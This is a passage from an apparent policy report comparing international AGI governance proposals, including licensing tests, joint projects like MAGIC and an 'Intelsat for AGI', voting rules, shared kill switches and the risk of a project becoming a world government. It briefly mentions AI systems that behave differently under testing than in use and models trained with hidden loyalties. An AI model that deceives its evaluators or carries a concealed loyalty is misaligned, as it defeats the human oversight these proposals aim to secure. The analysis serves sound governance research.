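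A licensed developer would face three rounds of checks. Before training, it would submit its safety methods and its conditions for stopping, which both the scientists and the ethicists must approve. During development, testers would try to make the system misbehave. Before release, the system would spend at least three months under observation. In tests, it must obey every shutdown command, behave safely on 99 percent of inputs designed to trick it, and stay within its ethical limits in more than 99.99 percent of 10,000 scenarios.

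More than 99.99 percent of 10,000 means no failures at all. Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, though. If a system fails at a true rate *f*, its chance of passing all 10,000 tests is:

(1 − *f*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

When *f* is 0.03 percent, this chance is about 5 percent. A perfect score therefore makes a failure rate above 0.03 percent unlikely, but a system with that rate that made a million decisions a day would fail 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a deceptive system might not. There is no accepted test for another requirement, that the system's goals stay stable while it repeatedly improves itself.

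Auditors would visit high-risk facilities every quarter and others once a year, and 30 percent of inspections would be unannounced. The independent auditors would change every two years so that they did not grow too close to the developers. A developer or state that disputed a decision would first try mediation, then go to an arbitration panel, which would have 60 days to decide, and finally appeal to a tribunal of nine judges. In an emergency, a hearing would take place within 48 hours. This dispute process is a useful addition to the measures in the previous section because it lets an accused state contest a finding without expelling the inspectors.

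Benefit sharing would have its own fund, with 40 percent of the money from international development banks and the rest from rich countries and companies. The fund would pay for regional research centres, training and technology transfer. Christoph suggests early trials of AI for teaching in rural South Asian schools and for diagnosing malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. Both uses need only existing kinds of AI, so IAIGO could offer them years before anyone had an AGI to share. Ho and colleagues warn that access to AI helps little where people lack the infrastructure and skills to use it.

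IAIGO would be partly coercive. It would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorized AGI, cut off violators' compute, restrict their trade in AI hardware, and turn to the Security Council if a state would not comply. Christoph's targets for success include participation by 90 percent of eligible countries and 80 percent compliance with IAIGO's rules. The compliance target is strange for a moratorium that a single laboratory could defeat, though it would be respectable for most international standards.

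### A UN agency that certifies national licences

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives more of the work to national governments, which would license AGI systems. A UN AGI Agency would certify that their licensing procedures were good enough. A participant in the study compared this to aviation, where each country licenses its own pilots and inspects its own aircraft under common international standards.

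The UN agency would also watch for early signs of superintelligence, write rules for how different countries' AGIs interact, and inspect AGI code at random. If an offender repeatedly broke the rules, it could work with governments to stop the offender's chip deliveries and limit its electricity.

The licensing scheme covers only nonmilitary systems, so the agency might certify every company in a country whose army was building AGI in secret. One participant asked how a civilian agency would stop AGI from spreading through military ones, and the study doesn't contain a good answer.

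The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, developed these ideas in two phases. It first asked 55 AGI experts 22 questions. Then, between 15 November and 31 December 2023, it ran a "real-time Delphi", an online survey in which participants could read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. The organizers wanted lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. About 39 percent of participants came from Europe and 3 percent from Africa.

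Participants rated how effective five models of global governance would be. Rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100 percent.

| Model | Very high or high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 30% | 19% | 179 |
| A UN AGI Agency that shares its work with other UN bodies | 47% | 29% | 25% | 184 |
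| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

This is weak support for a UN agency. Ninety participants rated the leading model favourably and 85 rated the UN AGI Agency favourably, with a model that had no central authority close behind. The organizers found these volunteers largely through their own network, so the percentages describe this group rather than experts in general. Some answers also suggest that participants gave the ideas limited scrutiny. Sixty percent gave a top rating to the idea that AGI should respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, although one participant objected that Asimov himself had shown the laws to be inadequate and contradictory.

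### Building AGI together

The supervised chip centres, which received the most low ratings, come closest to the second form of cooperation. Governments in a joint project do not have to trust one another's laboratories, because they all have a stake in the same laboratory.

The Forethought proposal and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, describe quite different versions of a cooperative organization. Forethought calls its project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that began operating communications satellites for its member countries in the 1960s.

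| | MAGIC | Intelsat-style project |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Powerful states such as the United States and China, with a coalition of others | The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Funding | Member states jointly, with no formula | Governments and companies buy shares |
| Site | One facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories | Data centres across the founding countries, half of the computing in the United States |
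| Security | Sensitive computers kept off the internet, and vetted staff working in separate groups | Encrypted model files divided among the founders, and kill switches in the data centres |
| Access to results | Members share discoveries and economic gains | Investors share profits, and cooperative non-members receive cheap, restricted use of the models |
| Outside projects | Forbidden above about 10²⁴ FLOP | Need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP |

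MAGIC would put safety ahead of speed. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that were equally capable but provably safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first results would be narrow systems for scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing these discoveries with every member would cost little. General-purpose systems, and the much larger economic gains expected from them, would come later.

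Opening the laboratory to all countries makes it harder to secure. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same performance from a smaller model, anyone who obtained the method could use it to make a larger model far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. States outside that inner group would have to trust the others, although a joint project was supposed to remove the need for such trust.

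The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public, as evidence that secrecy can work. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before the Americans had tested it. Spying by rival governments is a more relevant threat to MAGIC than discovery by the public.

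The Intelsat-style project aims to get well ahead of everyone else. It would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if compute continues to grow as it has. A project with a comfortable lead could pause for months at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. Forethought accepts that the extra money would also bring AGI sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the project's leaders would use their lead to slow down.

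The project's most original security measure is meant to keep any one founder, including the United States, from running off with the finished model. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted files, and two-thirds of them, or six out of nine, would have to agree to unlock the model. Forethought does not specify a method, but one has existed since 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published it. The key *k* is hidden in a curve with randomly chosen coefficients:

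*P*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore *k*, but five give no information about *k*. This protects the model in storage. To run the model, the project has to decrypt it inside a data centre, where the host country might seize it. As a second defence, leaders in every founding country could use the kill switches to shut the data centres down.

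A joint project also has to be able to stop itself. Its members might all be wrong about a system's safety, and by then no rival laboratory would be able to point this out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers this problem for a project run by the US government alone, but several of its suggestions would suit an international one. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. An expert board with legal authority would have to approve each major new stage, and staff who disagreed could object anonymously and have their objections formally resolved.

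### Who would enforce MAGIC's monopoly

MAGIC would rely on coercion to protect its cooperative laboratory's monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would have member states order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit and deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would verify each other's enforcement. The paper explicitly leaves open whether states would accept the moratorium and what laws they would need to enforce it. It does not explain who would act against a project in a non-member country that already had the chips.

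According to an estimate available in 2023, fewer than 100 organizations worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute for the most advanced models, which would have been a manageable number to police. The MIRI drafters estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above MAGIC's proposed limit.

MAGIC's caution makes enforcement even more important, because a laboratory that stops whenever it cannot prove a design safe will soon fall behind a competitor that keeps going. The Intelsat-style project is less vulnerable because it is meant to win any race, but it also depends on keeping others below a limit.

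The original Intelsat is a weak precedent for this because, like the space station, it could safely have rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and in 1984 the United States decided to let private satellite companies compete with Intelsat.

### A forbidden training run in a non-member state

Suppose a company in a country that has joined neither kind of organization starts a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips. As calculated earlier, the run will take about 29 days. It would use ten times the compute MAGIC allows and more than 100 times IAIGO's reporting threshold, but the Intelsat-style project would allow it. To exceed that project's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, the company would need a million chips, which very few countries could provide.

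If the company rents its chips from a cloud provider in a member state, that state can order the provider to close the account. The run then ends within hours, even if the company's own government disagrees. This is a form of coercion that governments routinely use on businesses.

If the company owns its chips, a rule-setting organization can ask the host government to explain, offer inspectors and technical help, and invite it to join. A joint project can also offer the company a contract or hire its researchers. None of this requires force, and it might be enough. The government may not have known about the run, or may prefer the chips and money that come with membership, and could then send its own police to stop the company.

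If the government refuses, a purely cooperative organization can do little more than publish what it knows. IAIGO's tribunal could hold its emergency hearing within 48 hours, but its ruling would not bind a state that had never accepted its authority. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could refuse to import AI from countries without the organization's certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has not certified. This could seriously hurt a company that depends on foreign customers, but the training run would be over long before the company had a product to export.

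Forethought would exclude the country from trade in AI and from its share of the joint project's profits, provided that the run was above the project's limit. The project sets aside 10 percent of its equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If it made $1 trillion in annual profit and 190 countries qualified, a country of 10 million people would receive:

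($50 billion ÷ 190) + ($50 billion × 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion) = about $324 million a year

This is about $32 per person, and the country would receive nothing until the project became profitable. A government that believed its company was close to AGI would hardly stop the company for that amount. Exclusion from AI trade would be a greater loss, particularly once other countries' economies depended on the project's systems.

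Any further step, such as suspending chip deliveries, sabotaging the data centre or attacking it, would have to come from member states or the Security Council. The organization would then face the problems described in the previous section, though perhaps with more governments on its side.

### The case for cooperation

Governments give more weight to rules they helped write. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. Many countries outside the FATF have adopted its standards because they consider them in their own interest. The evidence for this is a memorandum from the FATF's own secretariat, which leaves out part of the explanation. The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are wary of doing business with those countries, so a country may adopt the standards to keep its access to banking.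 Still, the FATF has spread its rules to most of the world without a police force.

Cooperation may also reveal information that inspectors would struggle to find. In the United States, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Christoph would similarly reduce penalties for developers who report their own violations and speed up approvals for those who accept closer monitoring. A developer who discovered that its agents had broken into another company would then have a reason to report it quickly, whereas its lawyers might advise it to wait if the agency were known mainly for closing laboratories. Self-reporting works for accidents, but a government that is deliberately cheating will not use it.

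Finally, a cooperative organization can give its members benefits that they would lose by leaving. North Korea gave up little when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that left the Intelsat-style project would lose its influence over AGI, its right to buy the best chips and its share of the profits. Once other states depended on the same systems, these losses would grow every year.

### Three objections

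Critics usually complain first that such organizations are slow. Ho and colleagues concede that international standard-setting takes a long time and that AI may change faster than the standards. Under Christoph's timetable, the moratorium would not come fully into force until the fifth year. In April 2024 the Millennium Project reported that many AGI experts thought AGI could arrive in three to five years. If they are right, IAIGO could be too late even if governments had started work as soon as Christoph finished writing.

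Defenders reply that a few leading states can begin with temporary rules and let others join later. Under Forethought's treaty, for example, members would replace the interim arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Governments can also move quickly when they are worried enough. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect 16 months after governments agreed on it in September 1987. But they already had a clear idea of which chemicals to restrict, and manufacturers were developing substitutes, whereas AGI has no comparable substitute.

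A second objection is that rules acceptable to everyone will be too weak. Suppose the lowest training limits that three states will accept are 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If all three must agree, the limit will be 10²⁷. Majority voting could bring it down to 10²⁵, but then the third state may leave, and it may have the most chips.

One answer is to let the stricter states form a club and restrict trade with countries outside it. This keeps the rules strong and gives outsiders a reason to accept them. Ho and colleagues warn that a club may find it harder to recruit other countries later, because those countries had no part in writing its rules. The other answer is to start with a weak limit and tighten it as the evidence improves. The Montreal Protocol's members did this repeatedly. This method suits a danger that grows gradually, but it is much riskier if the first serious accident could leave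 no chance to tighten the limit afterward.

Free riders are a harder problem. A country that stays out still benefits from everyone else's restraint and can run its own project while the others hold back. Let *B* be the value of membership to a country, *G* what it would gain by getting AGI on its own, and *p* its chance of succeeding. Leaving aside penalties and the danger to the country itself, it has a reason to join only when:

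*B* > *p* × *G*

If *G* is worth 100, a country with a 0.1 percent chance of success will join for benefits worth slightly more than 0.1, but a country with a 30 percent chance will want more than 30. Benefits therefore work best on the countries least likely to build AGI. Christoph would let reluctant states opt in to parts of the system, such as access to compute, without ratifying the full treaty. This could make the problem worse, because they might take the benefits and keep their own projects.

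A cooperative organization can make staying out less attractive as well as making joining more attractive. The MAGIC proposal cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of successful cooperation but does not mention that its members also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it. The treaty also gave poorer countries money to help them make the change, and eventually every UN member joined. A similar combination might work for AGI because so few suppliers make AI chips. It would work less well on the United States and China, which have far more chips. They would have to be persuaded mainly by the danger of AGI itself, since a government that believes AGI could destroy its own country has much less to gain from building it alone.

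### What UN bodies do in late 2026

The UN has begun some of the eight tasks that Ho and colleagues identified, mostly those that require the least authority.

| Task | UN work in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety research | No joint laboratory |
| Agreement on risks and opportunities | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Developing advanced AI | None |
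| Widening access | Training and advice, mainly for developing countries |
| Setting standards | Voluntary technical standards from the International Telecommunication Union, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics |
| Helping governments apply standards | UNESCO helps countries assess how ready they are |
| Monitoring compliance | No inspections or licensing of AI developers |
| Controlling inputs | None (some governments restrict chip exports themselves) |

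The Scientific Panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote their paper, co-chairs the panel. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, it has 40 members and will complete its first full assessment in 2027. By comparison, Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. AI has far less research of this kind to assess.

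The panel's preliminary report acknowledges that governments need evidence before they act on AI, but may have no time left to respond if they wait until it is conclusive, according to the panel's press release in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel can explain this to governments but cannot act for them, since its role is scientific rather than regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes. The report also found more than 40 existing sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), and that hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. Another voluntary code would therefore add little unless somebody checked its effects.

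Even a purely scientific body must deal with politics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that governments need assessments that account for political realities, but scientists must be free from political influence to be credible. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel's work is neutral. He notes that its report warns about a few companies' growing power over AI but also recommends spreading AI quickly, which would require large private investment. He argues that a programme meant to share AI's benefits could make poorer countries more dependent on the same companies.

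The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss the panel's findings, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. By November, new co-chairs were planning the second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

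## Who would control the enforcers

To stop an AGI project in the United States or China, an organization would need powers that neither government could overrule. Whoever controlled that organization could also use it to close a competitor's laboratory, shut down a weaker country's data centres or keep AGI for themselves. A veto would protect the major powers from such misuse, but it would also let them block enforcement against themselves, and they are the countries most likely to break the rules. Whether the organization could enforce its rules without being misused depends largely on how its members vote and what they can do about a bad decision.

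### Voting rules

Unanimity gives every member the most protection and is the hardest rule to use. Suppose 20 governments vote on whether to stop a project that really is dangerous, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36 percent

In reality the chance would be much lower if the project belonged to a member, because a government is unlikely to vote to punish itself.

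A great-power veto reduces the number of governments that can refuse enforcement. Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have abolished the veto for atomic violations. But the veto is useful because it keeps an international body from ordering an attack on a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

Under majority voting, no single member can block a decision. The IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions this way, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Governments tolerate this partly because the board can only report a violation, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto the response. They would be much less willing to let a majority order sabotage or air strikes.

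Weighted voting gives more votes to members with more money, people or power. This makes large countries more likely to join, but one of them may end up controlling the organization.

Another possibility is to let action go ahead unless enough members object. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it takes place unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state has no vote, so it needs 31 other governments to block the inspection. Nobody requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule remains untested. The MIRI agreement's challenge inspections are modeled on the convention's but require the governing council's consensus, so any council member can veto one.

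### The votes in the Intelsat-style project

In Forethought's proposed joint project, each country's votes would be proportional to its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that have kept to the project's limits on training and have not attacked its members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent.

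Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to agree to a major decision, so any four founders could block one. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out, so four founders could block a major decision only if they held more than a third of the votes.

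The table assumes that governments buy all the available shares, that every share carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares. "Non-founders" means the later investors and the countries in good standing.

| Group | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, draft treaty | Major decision, if six founders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Approve or block | Block only | Block only |
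| All nine founders | 67% | Approve or block | Approve or block | Approve or block |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Approve or block | Approve or block | Block only |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Neither | Block only | Block only |
| All non-founders | 33% | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The eight smaller founders | 15% | Neither | Neither | Block only |
| Any four of the eight | 7.5% | Neither | Neither | Block only |

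The nine founders together have just over two-thirds of the votes, so the non-founders fall a third of a percentage point short of a blocking share. Four small founders could block a major decision supported by members with 92.5 percent of the votes, but only if the treaty includes the founders' condition.

Some shares might not carry votes at all. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that merely stay in good standing may not vote either. If the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would have two-thirds by itself as soon as 22 percent of the equity had none:

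52 ÷ (100 − 22) = 66.7 percent

This would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent. If the project instead measured two-thirds against all the equity, and only the founders had votes, a major decision would need 66.7 of their 67 points, so almost any founder could block it. The draft allows either reading, and the other one would give the United States full control.

The major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting the values the AI must follow, deploying a model, releasing its files, amending the treaty and enforcing it. The United States could therefore block enforcement against itself. The list does not include starting a new training run, which may be the most dangerous decision. Members would agree by a two-thirds vote on a policy for scaling up safely, but if that policy did not cover a particular run, the United States could approve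 the run alone.

Forethought's stated reason for this is that the United States already dominates AI, and that the likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes. If that is right, even the power to block major decisions is a gain for the other founders. They would also hold parts of the key to the model and have access to the kill switches, which may restrain the United States more than their votes would.

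### A council of two

The MIRI agreement gives the United States and China equal power. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of the technical body. All of the council's own proposals need consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. A monitored training run also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

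When the two countries disagree, the existing rules stay in force, including the ban on large training runs, so neither government alone can relax the ban to please its own industry. This is a sensible default if the limits are right, but they may have to fall after a breakthrough in algorithms. The director-general can tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country could restore the old limits by refusing to approve the change.

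Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect for everyone once the council agrees. The council could therefore rewrite every other member's duties with two votes. The drafters want the council to be small enough to act quickly, and they expect it to grow as other powerful states negotiate their way in, each of which would gain a veto.

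The council also judges disputes, including complaints that a country has misused its right to attack a suspected project. If China complained about an American strike, the United States could veto a finding against itself. Two rivals with equal powers are unlikely to conspire against each other, so this arrangement gives them some protection. It gives much less to a third country if both rivals decide to destroy its data centre.

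### If the project becomes a government

Decisions about voting shares would matter far more if the organization built a superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first successful AGI project might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers find a way to make AGI reliably follow the instructions and values they choose.
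2. The project's governing board has the final say over those instructions, so it controls what the AGI does.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has a superintelligence, long before anyone else.
4. Unless others intervene quickly, the project gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.

At that point, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without a fight and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could give power back, for instance by releasing the model, but nobody could force it to.

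The third step is the most speculative. It requires fast progress that continues for a long time and depends on few people and suppliers outside the project. Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule out such progress, and notes that slow real-world adoption or fast competitors could prevent it. Nuclear weapons might also delay a decisive military advantage. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 plan for international control of AI computing, assumes that even after AGI a country like the United States would need more than three to five years to gain one, because a nuclear deterrent is easier to preserve than to defeat.

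If the argument is right, the type of project strongly affects how likely it is to become a world government. A private company is the least likely, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A single country's project might face threats of war or lose access to chipmaking equipment. An international project would be harder to restrain from outside because it would have more military power, fewer enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain.

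A joint project with a monopoly would go further, because the enforcers would have removed every rival laboratory on its behalf. This is a serious objection to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* and to any plan in which the same members run the only AGI project and decide which others to shut down. The remaining checks would be internal, and a member that seized control of a superintelligence might ignore the voting rules. An enforcement body that prevented everyone, including itself, from building AGI would not have this problem, though it could still abuse its power over chips.

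Forethought nevertheless prefers an international project to a national one, because if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It wants a coalition of democracies to run the project under temporary rules, with benefits and guarantees of sovereignty for everyone else. It argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies that number by only 80. The people left out would still have no vote on a body that might govern them, even if their exclusion looks like a small loss in this comparison.

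Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent. The lower figure gives some support to starting with democracies, though it is still worrying.

Votes would be fixed in advance, because after AGI a country could increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and so win any vote based on population. But fixed votes would become less fair as real populations changed, and Forethought has no full solution to this.

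As a more direct safeguard, the draft treaty for the Intelsat-style project would have members constrain the AI's instructions so that it could not be loyal to any single country or person. If this worked, seizing the data centre would not be enough to seize power. Inspectors would need a way to detect a hidden loyalty trained into the model, and there is no accepted test for that yet.

### Off-switches in many hands

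MSADS is meant to solve the problem by giving the power to build and the power to stop to different parties. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites, develop safe AI there and supply it to member states for approved uses. The plan extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence arrangement that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described.

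The IOCCR would have a strong executive modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which took over the regulation of coal and steel in six countries in 1952. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The organization could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against its misuse. Later it would return more of the computing power to its members and concentrate on monitoring.

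There would be three ways to stop a dangerous project:

- The IOCCR could withdraw a violator's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power. More severe penalties would need more votes.
- A minority of member states, tentatively about 30 percent, could use remote off-switches to shut down chips, including those of the IOCCR itself.
- In an extreme case, a single state could destroy a data centre with missiles. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

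The low threshold for the off-switches is meant to stop a powerful country from protecting its own project with the help of a few allies. Suppose there are 30 members and nine must agree to a shutdown. If each independently has a 40 percent chance of acting against a dangerous project, the chance that at least nine will do so is 91 percent. If the project's owner frightens the others until each has only a 20 percent chance of acting, this falls to 13 percent. The arrangement therefore works much less well against a country that can intimidate the other members.

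The same calculation shows why no state should be able to use the switches alone. If each of 30 states had a 2 percent chance of misusing them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or 45 percent

A requirement for nine states almost removes this danger if they act independently, but governments form blocs. If all 193 UN members joined and each counted equally, 58 of them could shut the system down. The 58 smallest have less than 1 percent of the world's population, and a rich country might be able to buy their support cheaply. A bloc could also threaten a shutdown to demand money or a larger share of the chips. According to the plan, the threshold may have to be higher, possibly above 50 percent, which could again let a large alliance protect its own project.

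Misuse would do serious harm, because the same chips would run the AI that hospitals, companies and governments depended on. MSADS does not say how many votes it would take to turn the chips back on. A minority could make a brief emergency halt permanent if restarting needed a large majority, and the owner's allies could cancel the halt at once if it needed few votes.

The switches must also work when whoever has the chips doesn't want them to. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce agreed rules. They warn that a bloc that designed this processor might exploit hidden flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. They propose that each bloc supply its own processor and that the chip lock itself if the two disagree. This guards against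 a secret override, but a fault or deliberate mismatch on one side could disable the chip.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss rules that expire unless the approving governments renew them. If chips stopped working when their rules expired, a single government could shut down the whole industry by not renewing them. To avoid this, the approvers could decide by supermajority, and the chips could fall back on a baseline set of rules when the approvers could not agree. Any system of shared switches seems to need such a baseline. It could let the chips keep running old models while blocking new training, so that a deadlock would stop AGI development without cutting off everyone's existing AI.

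The missiles are a weaker safeguard against tyranny than the off-switches. Every member would share the off-switches, but only states with long-range weapons could act alone, and they would risk nuclear war, as described earlier. MSADS also recommends that European governments announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention to push the United States and others into joining. Vague threats may keep a rival cautious, but they also make it easier to cross a line by accident. MSADS acknowledges uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm.

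Many off-switches would make it harder for one government or a captured IOCCR to use AGI against everyone else. They would protect much less against a large bloc, or against members who threaten a shutdown to get what they want. That may still be a good trade-off, since a wrongful shutdown can be reversed, while a dictatorship backed by superintelligence might be permanent.

### Limits on what the enforcers may do

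Besides setting voting rules, most proposals restrict what the deciders can do, most often through a narrow mandate. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the boards that review medical experiments, and concludes that a veto should apply at specific decision points and should not restrict knowledge. Nuclear rules, for example, restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. An AGI agency built on this principle could veto a training run but not a paper about training.

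The United States has not always followed this principle. Its export rules restricted cryptographic software until 1996, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. The MIRI agreement would deliberately abandon the principle by restricting research. Its mandate could also expand without a formal amendment, because the technical body can propose new limits and definitions for the council to accept. For example, lowering the limit on undeclared chips from 16 to one would look like a technical adjustment, but it would bring many more people under inspection. A narrow mandate is therefore most useful when the treaty limits how far officials can move the thresholds.

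Judicial review would let an accused developer or state challenge a decision before an independent court. In 2001 the UN froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism. He could not see the evidence or appeal. The European Union's highest court annulled the EU's version of the freeze in 2008, and the UN created an ombudsperson the following year to examine such cases. The UN did not lift its own freeze on Kadi's assets until 2012.

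A court can reverse a wrongful licence refusal or sanction, but not the bombing of a data centre. Christoph's organization would have a tribunal and emergency hearings within 48 hours, which could be quick enough to stop an unjustified seizure. The MIRI agreement has no court, and the published summary of MSADS doesn't provide for one, although the Coal and Steel Community had one. In 1958 that court annulled the executive's demand for money from an Italian steelmaker, Meroni, because the executive had handed its powers to a private body.

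Published findings let outsiders check the evidence before anyone acts on it, or at least afterwards. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later, but the public record made the mistake much harder to deny.

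An AGI agency would find it harder to publish, because a description of a forbidden method might help someone else use it. The MIRI agreement lets the director-general release detailed information if this may reduce the risk of human extinction. It also suggests adopting intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the source's permission, and notes that this rule can apply even to oversight bodies. If the rule kept evidence from a court, the court could do little to review the agency's actions.

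The 2003 case also shows why inspectors should be separate from those who order force. ElBaradei's inspectors had no war to justify, so they could report what they found. An earlier UN inspectorate in Iraq was less independent. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its monitoring work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, which seemed to confirm Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. The UN replaced the inspectorate that December. The MIRI agreement has a technical body inspect and member states use force, but the separation is incomplete because the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and either might use the information to choose targets. It would be better for the inspectors to give both countries the evidence of a violation but withhold unrelated military and commercial secrets.

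*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* also recommends automatic consequences as more effective than discretionary penalties. This is reasonable for a proven violation, but most early alarms are likely to be false, so an alarm should automatically trigger an inspection and nothing more severe.

Expiry dates force governments to reconsider powers that they might otherwise keep out of habit, but governments can still choose to keep them. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and it later made 14 of them permanent. Expiry worked better at Intelsat, where the interim agreement of 1964 gave the American member 61 percent of the votes and the permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973 capped any one member at 40 percent. The other members had bargaining power because the United States wanted a worldwide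 network. Other countries might have much less bargaining power in a new negotiation five years after AGI.

An expiry date is risky for a ban because a government could stockpile chips and wait for the ban to end. The MIRI agreement therefore has unlimited duration. As a compromise, the power to use force could expire regularly, while the limits on training stayed in place until members agreed to change them.

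### Watching chips and watching people

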